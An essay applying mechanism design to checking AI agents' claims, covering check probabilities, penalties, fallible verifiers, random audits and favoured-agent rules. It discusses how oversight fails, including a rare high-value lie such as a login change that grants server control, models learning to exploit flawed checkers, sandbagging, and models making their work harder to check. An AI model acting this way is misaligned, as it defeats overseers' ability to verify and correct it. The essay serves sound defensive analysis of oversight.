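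Rewards can replace penalties. *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection* (Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann, 2024) studies a government buying from a supplier whose production cost it doesn't know. The supplier can walk away after an inspection, so the government cannot impose a loss on it. Under the best mechanism, the government pays an uninspected supplier only its reported cost, and all the incentive for honesty comes from a bonus paid when an inspection confirms the report. The government never inspects any report with certainty, and it sometimes inspects a higher reported cost less often than a lower one, even though a supplier would cheat by overstating its cost. It also orders less from suppliers that report high costs, which limits what they can gain from exaggerating.

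The engineer can use the same idea. At p = 0.1, nine claims in ten go unchecked, and the engineer has to reward the true and false ones among them equally. Any difference in average reward between honest work and a lie must therefore come from the tenth that the engineer checks. For honest work to earn 1 point on average and a lie to earn nothing, a claim confirmed by a check must earn 10 points more than one shown to be false. The engineer can choose how to divide those 10 points between reward and penalty.

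| Points for an unchecked claim | Points for a confirmed claim | Points for an exposed lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −9 |
| 0.44 | 6 | −4 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |

The bottom row uses no penalty, but it makes an honest agent's pay depend on chance. It also relies on the engineer to pay ten points for work that is already finished, which is a problem if the engineer cannot make a binding promise.

### The single large lie

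If the overseer could make penalties as large as it liked, it would hardly need to check anything. Border and Sobel avoid this conclusion by assuming that nobody can lose more than they own, since courts would stop a manager from torturing subordinates. They limit rewards too, because an agent would not believe a promise of an enormous payment from someone who could not afford it. (When checks sometimes condemn a true claim, huge penalties also become dangerous for honest agents.)

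Once F has a limit, the required check probability depends on how much the agent could gain. The table fixes F at 9, then shows the penalty the engineer would need to keep the check probability at 10%.

| Gain from the lie (g) | Check probability needed if F = 9 | Penalty needed if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 81 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 729 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 9,000 |

Suppose one of the day's 100 claims is that a change to the login system is safe, when in fact it would give the agent control of the company's servers. If the agent values that control at 1,000 points, lying gains it 899 points on average at p = 0.1, and the penalty of 9 makes little difference. The agent would still report honestly on the other 99 tasks, because random checks are enough to deter smaller lies. The engineer can therefore learn almost nothing from its clean record on those tasks about what it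 will do with the login system.

The engineer could check every claim where a lie might be worth that much, or make the lie less valuable, for example by requiring a separate approval before any change to the login system takes effect. Either way, the engineer has to recognise these claims in advance. This is hard because g depends on what the agent wants, which the engineer may not know.

### What limits the penalty for an AI

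When the penalty is the loss of a permission or of future work, F cannot exceed the value the agent expects to lose. Suppose an agent makes one claim a day, earns 1 point a day from honest work, and each day has a 90% chance of being kept in use the next day. It expects to earn 9 more points in the future, so the threat of replacement gives F = 9, which is just enough to deter a lie worth 1 point at a check probability of 0.1. To deter the lie worth 1,000 at the same check probability, the agent would need to expect 9,000 future points, or about 25 years of honest work.

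Training reward seems to escape this limit, because a developer can set a reward of −9,000 as easily as −9. If so, the developer can satisfy the deterrence condition during training at any check rate above zero by choosing a large enough penalty.

A developer can set the penalty for a false claim as high as it likes, but how much a large penalty changes the model depends on the training method. One common method, *group relative policy optimisation*, has the model produce several answers to the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose nine of ten answers admit that the work is untested and score 0, while the tenth falsely claims success. If nobody checks the false claim, it scores 1, which the method rescales to +3. If a check exposes it, it scores −F, where F is the penalty,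 and the method rescales this to −3 whether F is 9 or 9,000. Because the two rescaled scores are equal in size, training favours the lie unless the developer checks at least half the time.

This calculation covers only groups with a single false answer, and some versions of the method leave out the division. When several of the ten answers are false and a check catches one of them, a large penalty does push the model away from lying, so rescaling weakens penalties most when lies are rare.

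Under any method, training also has few chances to correct a rare lie. If a model tells a certain kind of lie once in 10,000 tasks and the developer checks 1% of tasks, the developer penalizes that lie about once in a million tasks. A model that tells its one large lie only after training ends never receives the penalty. Large training penalties may therefore help against frequent small lies, which moderate penalties can already deter, but do much less to prevent the large one.

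### Using the agent's record

An overseer who deals with the same agent every day can adjust its treatment of the agent based on what past checks found. In Winston Harrington's 1988 model, a regulator sorts firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves a firm between them based on its record. The prospect of a move adds to the fine's deterrent effect, which could explain why many firms obey rules even though inspections are rare.

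The evidence for this scheme is mixed. In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had people play Harrington's game in a laboratory and found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. In *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, Raymond (1999) showed that Harrington's results may not hold when the regulator doesn't know what compliance costs each firm. An AI's overseer is in a similar position if it doesn't know what the AI gains from lying.

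In *Trust with Evidence*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) looks for the best way to combine checks with a lighter workload and dismissal. The example is a visa officer who must work to find out whether an applicant qualifies, and who prefers one of the two decisions regardless of the facts. The officer earns a fixed wage. The immigration authority can pay to check whether the officer did the work and what it showed.

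In the best arrangement for the authority, the probability of a check falls each time a check confirms that the officer complied. At first, the authority checks both kinds of decision to make sure the officer does the work. Later, it checks only the decision the officer is biased towards, which is again the claim a liar would want to make.

Ahmadzadeh also finds that the authority should eventually let a compliant officer skip some of the work, however cheap checks are and however costly the mistakes. A simplified version shows why. Suppose the officer earns 2 a day, careful work takes effort worth 1, and the job has a 90% chance of lasting to the next day. Skipping the work saves 1 today, but if a check exposes this, the officer loses the job. An officer who will always have to work expects the rest of the job to be worth 9, so the authority must check with a probability of at least 1/9,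 or 11%. Promising to let the officer eventually stop working on full pay makes the job worth more, which lowers the required probability on every day before the rest begins. It is 8% when the rest is ten days away and 5.6% on the day before it begins.

The authority can also save checks by dismissing the officer, but it sometimes dismisses an honest one. If the bias is strong, a long run of unchecked decisions in the officer's preferred direction can lead to dismissal even if every decision was correct. If the authority can't commit to keeping its promises, it may still dismiss the officer but never grants permanent rest, because it would rather fire someone it doesn't expect to work.

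An AI may not mind effort, so it is unclear what would correspond to a lighter workload. The nearest equivalent might be a period when the AI can follow its own preferences without being checked. That is reasonable if the worst outcome is a few wrong visa decisions, but much less so if the AI could use the period to tell the single large lie.

### Checks on companies that run AI models

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies a case where the agent is a company that runs language models for customers and can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than it promised. In the systems it examines, each provider deposits cryptocurrency. A verifier reruns a small share of the queries, about 0.5% to 1% in practice, and the system takes part of the deposit if it detects cheating. A provider keeps its savings even when caught, so the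 condition for a single query, p·F ≥ g, is slightly stricter than before.

This condition can hold at the start and fail later. Suppose the deposit is 100, the penalty is 10% of whatever remains, the check probability is 0.1, and cheating saves 1 each round. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is just enough to offset the saving. But after a provider has paid one penalty, its deposit is 90 and the expected penalty is only 0.9. Cheating is then profitable, and becomes more so with each further penalty.

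To rule out constant cheating, the initial deposit must be larger by a factor that depends on how long the provider expects to stay. If the provider has a 95% chance of continuing after each round, the deposit must be at least 119. At 99%, it must be at least 199, because the provider has longer to profit once its deposit has shrunk. Taking the whole deposit and expelling the provider would solve the problem, but existing systems avoid this because two honest runs of the same model can disagree, for instance when machines round differently.

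Shang and colleagues calculate that constant cheating would raise a provider's income by 1.5% to 8% in three existing systems. These figures deserve some scepticism, because the formula assumes that the expected penalty only equals the saving. Elsewhere, Shang and colleagues put deposits at 1,000 to 10,000 times the payment for a query. With a 1% check rate and a penalty of 20% of the deposit, the expected penalty would be at least two payments, while the saving is at most 0.4 of a payment. By that calculation, the deposits are large enough to deter cheating, at least until repeated penalties have used up most of them.

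Their remedy is to check suspicious providers more often. The system scores each provider's suspiciousness from signs such as unusual word statistics, changes in response time, and disagreement with other providers on the same query. In a test case with deliberately weak penalties, the system must check 37% of the time without using the score. If the check rate rises with the score, a provider with a clean record needs checks only 14.5% of the time.

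This saving depends on cheating leaving traces. Shang and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of promised and substitute models, and found that the traces grew stronger as the substitute answered a larger share of queries. If a substitute matched the promised model on every trace they measure, the saving would disappear. Their proof covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate, but they simulated some other strategies, including one in which the provider cheats heavily and then leaves. To deter that strategy, the system keeps part of the deposit at risk after the provider asks to withdraw, for 200 days in their suggested settings.

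## What changes when a check can miss a lie or condemn a true claim?

The deterrence condition assumes that a check always reveals the truth, but real checks are sometimes wrong. Rerunning the tests will miss a bug that no test covers, and a test that sometimes fails on working code can condemn a true claim. Let d be the probability that a check exposes a false claim, and a the probability that it condemns a true one. A perfect check has d = 1 and a = 0.

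Suppose the agent decides before each task whether to test its code, and will report "tested" either way. Skipping the tests saves effort worth g. If a check exposes the lie, the agent must run the tests after all, so it loses g and also pays F. An honest agent saves nothing, and pays F if a check wrongly condemns its work. On average, the two choices earn:

- Lying: (1 − p·d)·g − p·d·F
- Honesty: −p·a·F

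Honesty pays at least as well as lying when

p ≥ g/(d·g + (d − a)·F)

With g = 1 and F = 9, a perfect check requires p = 0.1, as before. If checks miss one lie in five (d = 0.8) but raise no false alarms, p must be 0.125. If they also condemn one true claim in ten (a = 0.1), p must be about 0.14. An engineer who can check only ten claims in a hundred would have to raise the penalty F instead, to 11.5 without false alarms and 13.1 with them.

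False alarms weaken deterrence because they reduce what an agent gains by being honest. They don't affect an agent choosing between a lie and an admission if the engineer never checks admissions. In that case the formula applies with a = 0.

Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, discuss a similar condition for courts, assuming that criminals keep their gains even when convicted. In the symbols used here, the condition is (d − a)·F > g, so an extra wrongful conviction weakens deterrence as much as an extra wrongful acquittal. If people dislike risk, wrongful convictions weaken it more. In their two laboratory experiments, participants could steal from each other under different error rates, and wrongful punishment did weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittal. They attribute the difference to ordinary risk aversion rather than to any special dislike of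 unjust punishment.

False alarms also change who gets punished. If 20 of the day's 100 claims are false, ten random checks cover two false claims and eight true ones on average. They expose 1.6 of the false claims and condemn 0.8 of the true ones, so a third of the condemned claims are true. If deterrence then cuts the number of false claims to 2 in 100, about six in seven condemned claims are true. The engineer should therefore look again at each condemned claim before imposing a penalty, which is manageable because there is only about one a day.

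### When checking everything is not enough

If (d − a)·F is smaller than (1 − d)·g, the formula gives a checking probability above 1, so the engineer can't deter the lie even by checking every claim. For example, a check that exposes half of all false claims and condemns 45% of true ones would need p = 1.05 when g = 1 and F = 9. If d equals a, the verdict carries no information, and a larger penalty doesn't help either.

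Large lies reach this limit first. With d = 0.8, a = 0.1 and F = 9, checking every claim deters only lies worth up to 31.5 points. The lie about the login system was worth 1,000 points. A perfect check could deter it with the penalty still at 9, but this one would need a penalty of at least 286.

### How often real checkers err

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to train language models. The table applies the formula to three error rates from the survey, again with F = 9. A wrong answer counts as a false claim, although the models in these studies may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

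| Checker | d | a | Check probability needed if g = 1 | Largest lie that checking every claim deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | no limit |
| Fixed rules that compare final answers in mathematics | 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | no limit |
| A model trained to score answers (AceMath-7B-RM) | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 265 points |
| A language model judging answers in mathematics | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 13 points |

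The third row comes from a test with artificially corrupted answers, so it is not closely comparable with the others. Still, the last column shows why missed lies matter so much when the stakes are high. The scoring model can deter much larger lies than the language model because it misses so few, even though it condemns far more true claims.

If errors fall at random, training can tolerate many of them. When an accepted answer scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, right answers score d − a more than wrong ones on average. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of training that if this difference is positive, the AI eventually learns to give right answers, and errors only slow it down. If the difference is zero, the AI learns nothing, and if it is negative, the AI learns to give wrong answers. Experiments on a small model that writes Python code showed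 the same turning point at zero.

But an agent may learn which lies pass instead of lying at random. Gupta and Joshi report that some language models used as judges will approve a response that consists only of a colon. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed checkers. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer because the model had learned to produce near misses. Another accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model ended up writing useless code with almost no correct answers.

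In both cases d fell towards zero during training, so an average d measured on ordinary mistakes can be far too high. The engineer should use the d of the lie most likely to pass, among those the agent can find.

### Choosing the test

Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, study an overseer who can choose among several pass-or-fail tests. The agent reports its type, the overseer picks a test based on the report, and the agent decides whether to try. If it tries, its true type determines its chance of passing. Any type can fail on purpose without the overseer knowing, as in sandbagging.

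Suppose an agent claims to be a security specialist. It might really be a generalist, or a memoriser that has seen many standard exercises. The engineer has three tests, with these chances of passing:

| True type | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Generalist | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Memoriser | 20% | 40% | 50% |

Test A is better than test B for checking this claim. Suppose the engineer gives test A but counts each pass with a probability of two-thirds. Specialists then get through 60% of the time, the same as on test B. Generalists get through 20% of the time, compared with 30% on test B, and memorisers 13%, compared with 40%. The engineer can therefore use test A to achieve anything they could achieve with test B.

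Ball and Kattwinkel call test A *more discerning* for the specialist. In general, one test is more discerning than another for a given type if the overseer can convert its results in this way so that that type does as well as it would on the other test, and no other type does better than it would on the other test. The conversion may count some failures as passes, but it must never favour a failure over a pass, or agents would gain by failing on purpose.

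Tests A and C cannot be ranked because test A is better at keeping out memorisers and test C is better at keeping out generalists. The engineer may therefore do best to pick one of them at random. A single test is best at screening out all impostors only if it is more discerning than every other available test. It is more discerning if the claimed type is more likely to pass it than to pass any other test, and every impostor is less likely to pass it than to pass any other test. For example, if each type holds its own document and a scanner misses a mismatch with some fixed probability, the best test is to ask for the claimed type's document.

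When every type has a best test, the overseer loses nothing by always using the best test for the type an agent claims to be. The overseer then needs to know only how likely each type is to pass as each other type. If honest agents always pass, these probabilities must satisfy a version of Green and Laffont's nested range condition. For example, if level 1 agents pass as level 2 half the time, and level 2 agents pass as level 3 half the time, then level 1 agents must pass as level 3 at least a quarter of the time.

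Ball and Kattwinkel then work out how the best mechanism changes as tests become more precise. Their example is a seller who can partly verify how much a buyer values a good. An honest buyer always passes the test, while a buyer who lies passes with probability e^(−λ·gap), where the gap is the difference between the true and claimed values and λ is the test's precision. A buyer who fails gets nothing and pays nothing. If the good costs nothing to make and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give the following results.

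| Precision (λ) | Chance that a buyer with value 1 passes as one with value 0.5 | Lowest value the seller serves | Price for a buyer with value 1 | Average revenue per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no verification) | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Unlimited (full verification) | 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Without verification, the seller charges everyone 0.50. With full verification, each buyer pays exactly what the good is worth to them. With an imperfect test, prices rise with the buyer's value, but only as fast as the risk of failing the test allows. Each improvement in the test helps the seller a little, so even a weak test is worth having if it is free.

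The seller needs precise tests because a buyer who fails one can walk away. Ball and Kattwinkel note that if the seller could impose unlimited penalties, a fallible test would work almost as well as a perfect one. In their example, this would not harm honest buyers, because they never fail. Large penalties are riskier when tests raise false alarms. With d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, if an engineer checks just often enough to deter a lie worth 1 point, an honest agent loses an average of about 0.13 points per claim when F = 9. When F = 9,000, the average loss is similar, at 0.14 points, but it comes from a 9,000-point penalty on one honest claim in 63,000.

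### When the agent may be wrong about its own work

An agent can honestly believe its code works and be wrong. *Optimal Allocation with Noisy Inspection* (Khalfan, 2023) studies an overseer who decides whether to accept an agent, such as a job applicant or a project seeking a grant. The agent always wants to be accepted but has only a rough idea of its own value to the overseer. A costly inspection reveals that value, so it informs the overseer as well as deterring exaggeration. Neither side can pay the other.

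Suppose the coding agent proposes changes that save the engineer five hours if they work and waste five hours if they don't. The agent is confident about half of its proposals, and 70% of those work. It is doubtful about the rest, and 2% of those work. It takes the engineer half an hour to find out whether a change works.

Accepting a confident proposal without inspecting it gains 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 hours on average. Inspecting it first, and accepting it only if it works, gains 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 hours. The engineer would therefore inspect confident proposals even if the agent were certain to be honest.

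The engineer would rather reject doubtful proposals without inspecting them, because an inspection takes 0.5 hours and gains only 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 hours on average. But the agent would then call every proposal confident, since a doubtful proposal would have a 2% chance of passing inspection if called confident and no chance otherwise. The engineer can remove this incentive by accepting a random 2% of doubtful proposals without inspection. This loses about 0.1 hours per doubtful proposal, compared with 0.4 for inspecting them all.

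Khalfan proves that, unless the overseer does better by treating everyone alike, the best mechanism is to inspect every agent that makes a high report and accept those whose value exceeds a threshold. The overseer never inspects agents that make low reports, but accepts a small share of them. The threshold is above zero, so the overseer turns away some agents that inspection shows to be slightly worth accepting. This makes exaggeration less attractive, which reduces the number of low-value agents the overseer has to accept. The overseer also inspects some agents that it would have accepted or rejected without inspection if it had known what they know.

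In this model the inspection itself is exact, but Khalfan states that similar results hold when it is not. For an engineer who uses penalties, honest agents' mistakes add to the false alarms. If one honest claim in ten is wrong and checks have d = 0.8 and a = 0.1, a check condemns an honest agent 17% of the time, compared with 10% if honest claims were always right.

Theory about fallible checks still has gaps. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves noisy checks as an open problem for its audit rules. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) covers a case in which errors do little harm. Several agents compete for a resource, and an audit cannot catch anyone who overstates their need by up to a fixed amount. All the agents then overstate by that amount, so their reported needs stay in the same order and the planner can still pick the agent with the greatest need.

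### What a random sample can reveal

An overseer can use checks to deter false claims and to measure how common they are. Deterrence depends on what the agent expects to lose. Measurement works even if the penalty is zero, but depends on how many claims the overseer has checked.

If a share q of claims is false and checks are perfect, n random checks all come back clean with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability is 5% when q is about 3/n, so after n clean checks the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3/n of the claims are false. For small samples, the exact limit is a little lower. After ten clean checks in a day, the engineer still cannot rule out that a quarter of the claims are false, even though checking at that rate is enough to deter a lie worth 1 point when F = 9. After a month of clean checks, 300 in all, the limit falls to 1%.

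If checks miss some lies but raise no false alarms, the limit becomes 3/(d·n). The overseer can make up for a very weak check by using it many times. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to companies that secretly run a cheaper model than they promised, which Shang and colleagues also studied. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then asks the company to prove how far its computation differed from the promised model's. Suppose the company cheats on 10% of requests and a check exposes only 1% of those. Each random check then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the company, and about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching it.

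In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a check exposed at least 1.3% of the requests that the company ran at reduced numerical precision and over 40% of those it ran on a smaller model. But the figure of 3,000 checks assumes no false alarms. To protect honest companies, Guo and colleagues would reject a company only if 3,000 checks in a day produced at least four flags. This rule lowers the chance of catching the cheat on a given day from 95% to a little over 30%, although the cheat would almost certainly be caught within a month.

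This rule is safe for honest companies only if false alarms are extremely rare. Guo and colleagues put the rate below one in 100,000, but they tested only a few thousand honest requests and saw no false alarms. By the 3/n rule, a sample of that size shows only that the rate is below roughly one in a thousand. At one in a thousand, an honest company would be flagged three times a day, as often as the cheating produces a flag. The one-in-100,000 figure comes from a statistical model of rare events that they fitted to the honest results, so the guarantee depends on how good that fit is.

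When false alarms are common, the engineer can't expect a clean sample even from an honest agent. They can still estimate the share of false claims, because checks flag a share d of the false claims and a share a of the true ones:

share of false claims = (share flagged − a)/(d − a)

If d = 0.8, a = 0.1 and checks flag 17% of claims, about 10% are false. If checks flag 10%, the estimate is zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978, for language models that grade other models' answers. The engineer also has to estimate d and a, using claims they already know to be true or false. The result is much less precise when d is close to a. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the estimate grows with 1/(d − a)², so if d − a halves, the engineer needs about four times as many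 checks for the same precision.

### Lies that a sample will miss

The engineer can learn little about very rare lies from random checks. If an agent lies once in 10,000 claims, 3,000 perfect checks have only a 26% chance of catching a lie. To show that fewer than one claim in 10,000 is false, the engineer would need about 30,000 clean checks, which would take more than eight years at ten a day.

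A larger sample doesn't help catch a lie that every check misses. Using several different checkers helps only if they fail on different claims. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine language models from seven developers with the majority view of 100 people on how pairs of sentences relate to each other. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

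Many of these items were ambiguous enough that people disagreed too, so the models might share fewer errors on clearer questions. But Kohli found a similar overlap when the models judged which of two responses was better. Kohli estimates that the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and that adding more models like them would never raise that above about 2.6. An engineer worried about lies that all such models miss would gain more from a different kind of check, such as running the code, than from a tenth model.

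## When several AIs compete, whose claim should be checked?

An engineer can ask several models for the same piece of work and adopt only one result. Each model makes a claim about its own result, and the engineer has to decide which claim to check. Because the models compete, the engineer can penalize one caught lying by adopting another's result, so no fine is needed.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) derives the best rule for choices like this, such as a government choosing a town for a new hospital or a funding agency choosing among researchers. Each candidate knows how much value it would create for the overseer, but wants to be chosen regardless of that value. Monetary transfers aren't allowed. The overseer can check a candidate, at a cost of c, to learn its true value.

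### The objective and the constraint

Let v be the value of candidate i's proposal. A rule sets two probabilities for each candidate: W, the chance that it wins, and Q, the chance that it wins after a check. The engineer chooses the rule to maximise the expected value of

the sum over all candidates of (W·v − Q·c)

A false claim succeeds only if the engineer adopts the proposal without checking it. Honesty is therefore a candidate's best choice if, for every true value v and every false claim v′,

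W(v) ≥ W(v′) − Q(v′)

where W and Q are averages over what the rivals might have. The right-hand side does not depend on v, since a given lie works equally well for a terrible proposal and a mediocre one. So the engineer only has to worry about whichever type of candidate has the smallest chance of winning honestly. If that chance is m, the cheapest rule that keeps everyone honest has Q(v) = W(v) − m.

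A candidate with a higher guaranteed chance of winning has less reason to lie, so the engineer can check it less often but must sometimes accept its poor proposals.

### Building the rule

Suppose models A and B each propose a design, and each design's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A check costs 0.08. If the engineer never checks, both models will claim the maximum and the engineer gets an average design, worth 0.5. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain their rule by starting with a simple one and improving it:

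1. **Always check the highest claim, and adopt that design if the claim is true.** The better of two designs is worth 0.667 on average, so the engineer gets 0.587 after paying for the check.
2. **Don't check if both claims are below 0.08.** Such a design is worth less than the check. Even if the engineer adopts nothing in these cases, the payoff rises very slightly.
3. **Adopt one of the two designs anyway in these cases.** A poor design is still worth something, so the payoff rises slightly again.
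4. **Decide in advance that it will be A's.** If B claims less than 0.08, A now wins whatever it says. It can't gain by lying, so the engineer need not check it even when its claim is high. The payoff rises to 0.593.
5. **Raise the cut-off for B's claim.** The best cut-off is 0.4, which gives 0.608.

To find the best cut-off, suppose B's design is worth x. Adopting A's design unchecked gives 0.5 on average. Checking the higher claim gives the better of the two designs, worth (1 + x²)/2 on average, minus c. The two options are equally good when x² = 2c, so the cut-off is the square root of 2c, or 0.4.

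A is the *favoured agent*. If B claims less than 0.4, the engineer adopts A's design without checking it. Otherwise, the engineer checks the higher claim and adopts that design if the claim is true. Compared with always checking, this rule saves the engineer 0.032 on checks but loses 0.011 by sometimes adopting the worse design.

| Cost of a check | Cut-off for B's claim | How often the engineer checks | Payoff | Payoff from always checking |
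|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 | 37% | 0.551 | 0.467 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 0.500 | 0.167 |

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no rule does better than the best favoured-agent rule. Any other optimal rule is essentially a random mixture of equally good favoured-agent rules.

The engineer makes at most one check per decision, however many models compete. With four rivals to A instead of one, the cut-off stays at 0.4. The engineer then checks 97% of the time, but still checks only the highest claim.

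The rule has two weak points. First, every check confirms an honest claim, so the engineer needs commitment to keep checking. Second, if B's design is worth less than 0.4, B loses whether or not it lies, so it gains nothing by being honest. Economists can also solve the problem by recasting it as one about hard evidence, which helps show when commitment matters.

A fine fixes the second problem and also saves checks. If winning is worth 1 point to each model and a caught liar is also fined F points, the engineer needs only 1/(1 + F) of the checks, which is the deterrence condition with g = 1. With F = 9, the average cost of checking a claim falls from 0.08 to 0.008. The best cut-off drops to 0.13 and the payoff rises to 0.659, close to the 0.667 the engineer would get from seeing both values for free.

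### Which model should be the default?

When candidates differ, the engineer can compute a score, v* − c, for each. Here v* is the number at which the candidate's average value equals the average of the larger of v and v*, minus c. The candidate with the highest score should be the favoured agent, and a rival's claim minus its own checking cost must exceed that score. In the example v* is 0.4, so the score is 0.32.

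Ben-Porath and colleagues show that three things raise a candidate's score:

- **Better proposals.** Adopting one unchecked is then less of a risk.
- **More consistent proposals.** A check then tells the engineer less.
- **A higher cost of checking.** The engineer checks the favoured agent least often, so it pays to favour a candidate that is expensive to check.

Occasional very high values don't improve an agent's score, which depends only on how likely values below v* are. The favoured agent also need not win most often. In one of their examples, it wins only slightly more than 1% of the time because its rival almost always clears the threshold.

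A higher checking cost raises an agent's score, which is a problem because a model may be able to make its own work harder to check. Suppose B's designs are so tangled that checking one costs 0.2. B's score rises from 0.32 to 0.43, so it replaces A as the favoured agent. Its chance of winning rises from 42% to 58%, and the engineer's payoff falls from 0.608 to 0.594. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge this incentive and suggest that an overseer may want to modify the rule when candidates can affect the cost. The engineer could, for example, choose the default on past performance alone and reject work that doesn't meet a standard of clarity.

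The default need not be an AI's proposal. Suppose the company already has a design worth 0.4. The engineer can treat it as a candidate with a checking cost of zero and a score of 0.4. That beats A's 0.32, so the existing design should be the default, even though an unchecked design from A is worth 0.5 on average. The engineer replaces it only if a model claims more than 0.48 and passes a check. This rule gives a payoff of 0.624. A decent fallback makes checks more useful because the engineer can reject what fails.

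### Why the best rule has a threshold

*A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) gives a shorter proof that a threshold is best. Substituting Q = W − m into the objective turns each candidate's contribution into the average of W·(v − c), plus m·c. If the guaranteed chances m are fixed for now, the engineer wants to give the largest chances of winning to the types with the highest v − c.

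The one limit on this is that candidates above a given level can't win more often than such a candidate turns up. The engineer can therefore work downwards, giving the highest type as large a chance as the limit allows, then the next highest, and so on. The threshold is the point where the remaining probability is just enough to give every lower type its guaranteed chance. The last step, from Ben-Porath and colleagues, is to choose the guarantees. For a given threshold, the payoff is linear in the guarantees, so the engineer loses nothing by giving the whole guarantee to one candidate.

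Erlanson and Kleiner also prove that for any rule under which honesty is a candidate's best choice given what it expects of its rivals, there is another under which honesty is still best when the candidate knows its rivals' values exactly. The second rule gives candidates the same chances of winning and requires the same expected number of checks. The engineer can therefore let the models read each other's proposals.

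To make honesty best even when rivals lie, the rule must also cover what happens after a check exposes a lie. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest that the overseer pick another candidate at random, check it, and choose it only if it told the truth. The equivalence can fail when checks are imperfect, so an engineer using such checks may need extra ones to get the same protection.

### When a liar keeps part of the prize

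The favoured-agent rule assumes that a caught liar gets nothing from winning. But an engineer may learn a design's true value only after using it for some months, by which time the model has already had part of the benefit. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, study this case, in which the overseer learns the winner's true value for free after awarding the prize, but can then take back only a share s of it.

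If the engineer adopts the design with the highest claim, a model with a poor design has almost no chance of winning honestly. It does better by claiming the maximum and losing part of the prize. Models with average designs then have to exaggerate too, until every model claims the maximum. To prevent this, the engineer must let the weakest candidate win at least 1 − s times as often as the strongest.

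With enough candidates, the best rule is for the engineer to draw the winner at random from a shortlist. Every model that claims a value above a bar goes on the shortlist, and each of the others goes on it with a fixed probability. For A and B with s = 0.5, the bar is 0.586 and a model that claims a value below it has a 29% chance of making the shortlist. A model above the bar then wins 71% of the time, and an honest model below it wins 35% of the time. A model below the bar that claims to be above it also wins 71% of the time, but it keeps only half the prize, so on average it gets no more than it would by being honest.

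The engineer's average payoff cannot exceed a certain ceiling, however many candidates there are. If values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the equation gives a ceiling of 1/(1 + √(1 − s)).

| Share of the prize the engineer can take back | Highest possible payoff | Candidates needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 6 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 26 |

The best of ten designs is worth 0.91 on average, but an engineer who can take back 90% of the prize gets no more than 0.76 from ten models. Each extra rival reduces a weak model's chance of winning honestly, so the engineer has to make the lottery less selective to keep weak models honest. With fewer candidates than the minimum in the table, the engineer does best by adopting the highest claim but limiting how high and how low claims can be.

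*Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (Li, 2017) studies the case where checks are costly and penalties are limited. With few candidates, the best rule has a single threshold, as in the favoured-agent rule. With more candidates, the overseer also sets a second, higher threshold and picks at random among those who claim to be above it. With very many, the two thresholds merge, and the overseer uses a shortlist and checks the winner only if it claimed to be above the merged threshold.

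The number of candidates also affects which ones to favour. Li agrees that an overseer with few candidates should favour the more consistent ones, but with many candidates it should favour the riskier ones. Under a shortlist, the overseer picks favoured candidates more often whether they are above or below the bar, and a riskier group contains more excellent proposals.

An overseer may need to score every model instead of choosing one, but weak models still need a reason to be honest. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a scheme that gives every report below a cut-off a score equal to the cut-off, without checking it. Above the cut-off, the probability of a check rises with the report. If the cut-off is 0.4 and a caught liar scores zero, the overseer must check a claim of 0.8 half the time.

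### When proposals arrive one at a time

The engineer may have to accept or reject each proposal before seeing the next. *Dynamic Mechanisms with Verification* (Epitropou and Vohra, 2019) finds that when nothing distinguishes the proposals beforehand, the engineer should set a threshold for each one, and check and accept the first that exceeds its threshold. If none does, the engineer should accept the last proposal without checking it.

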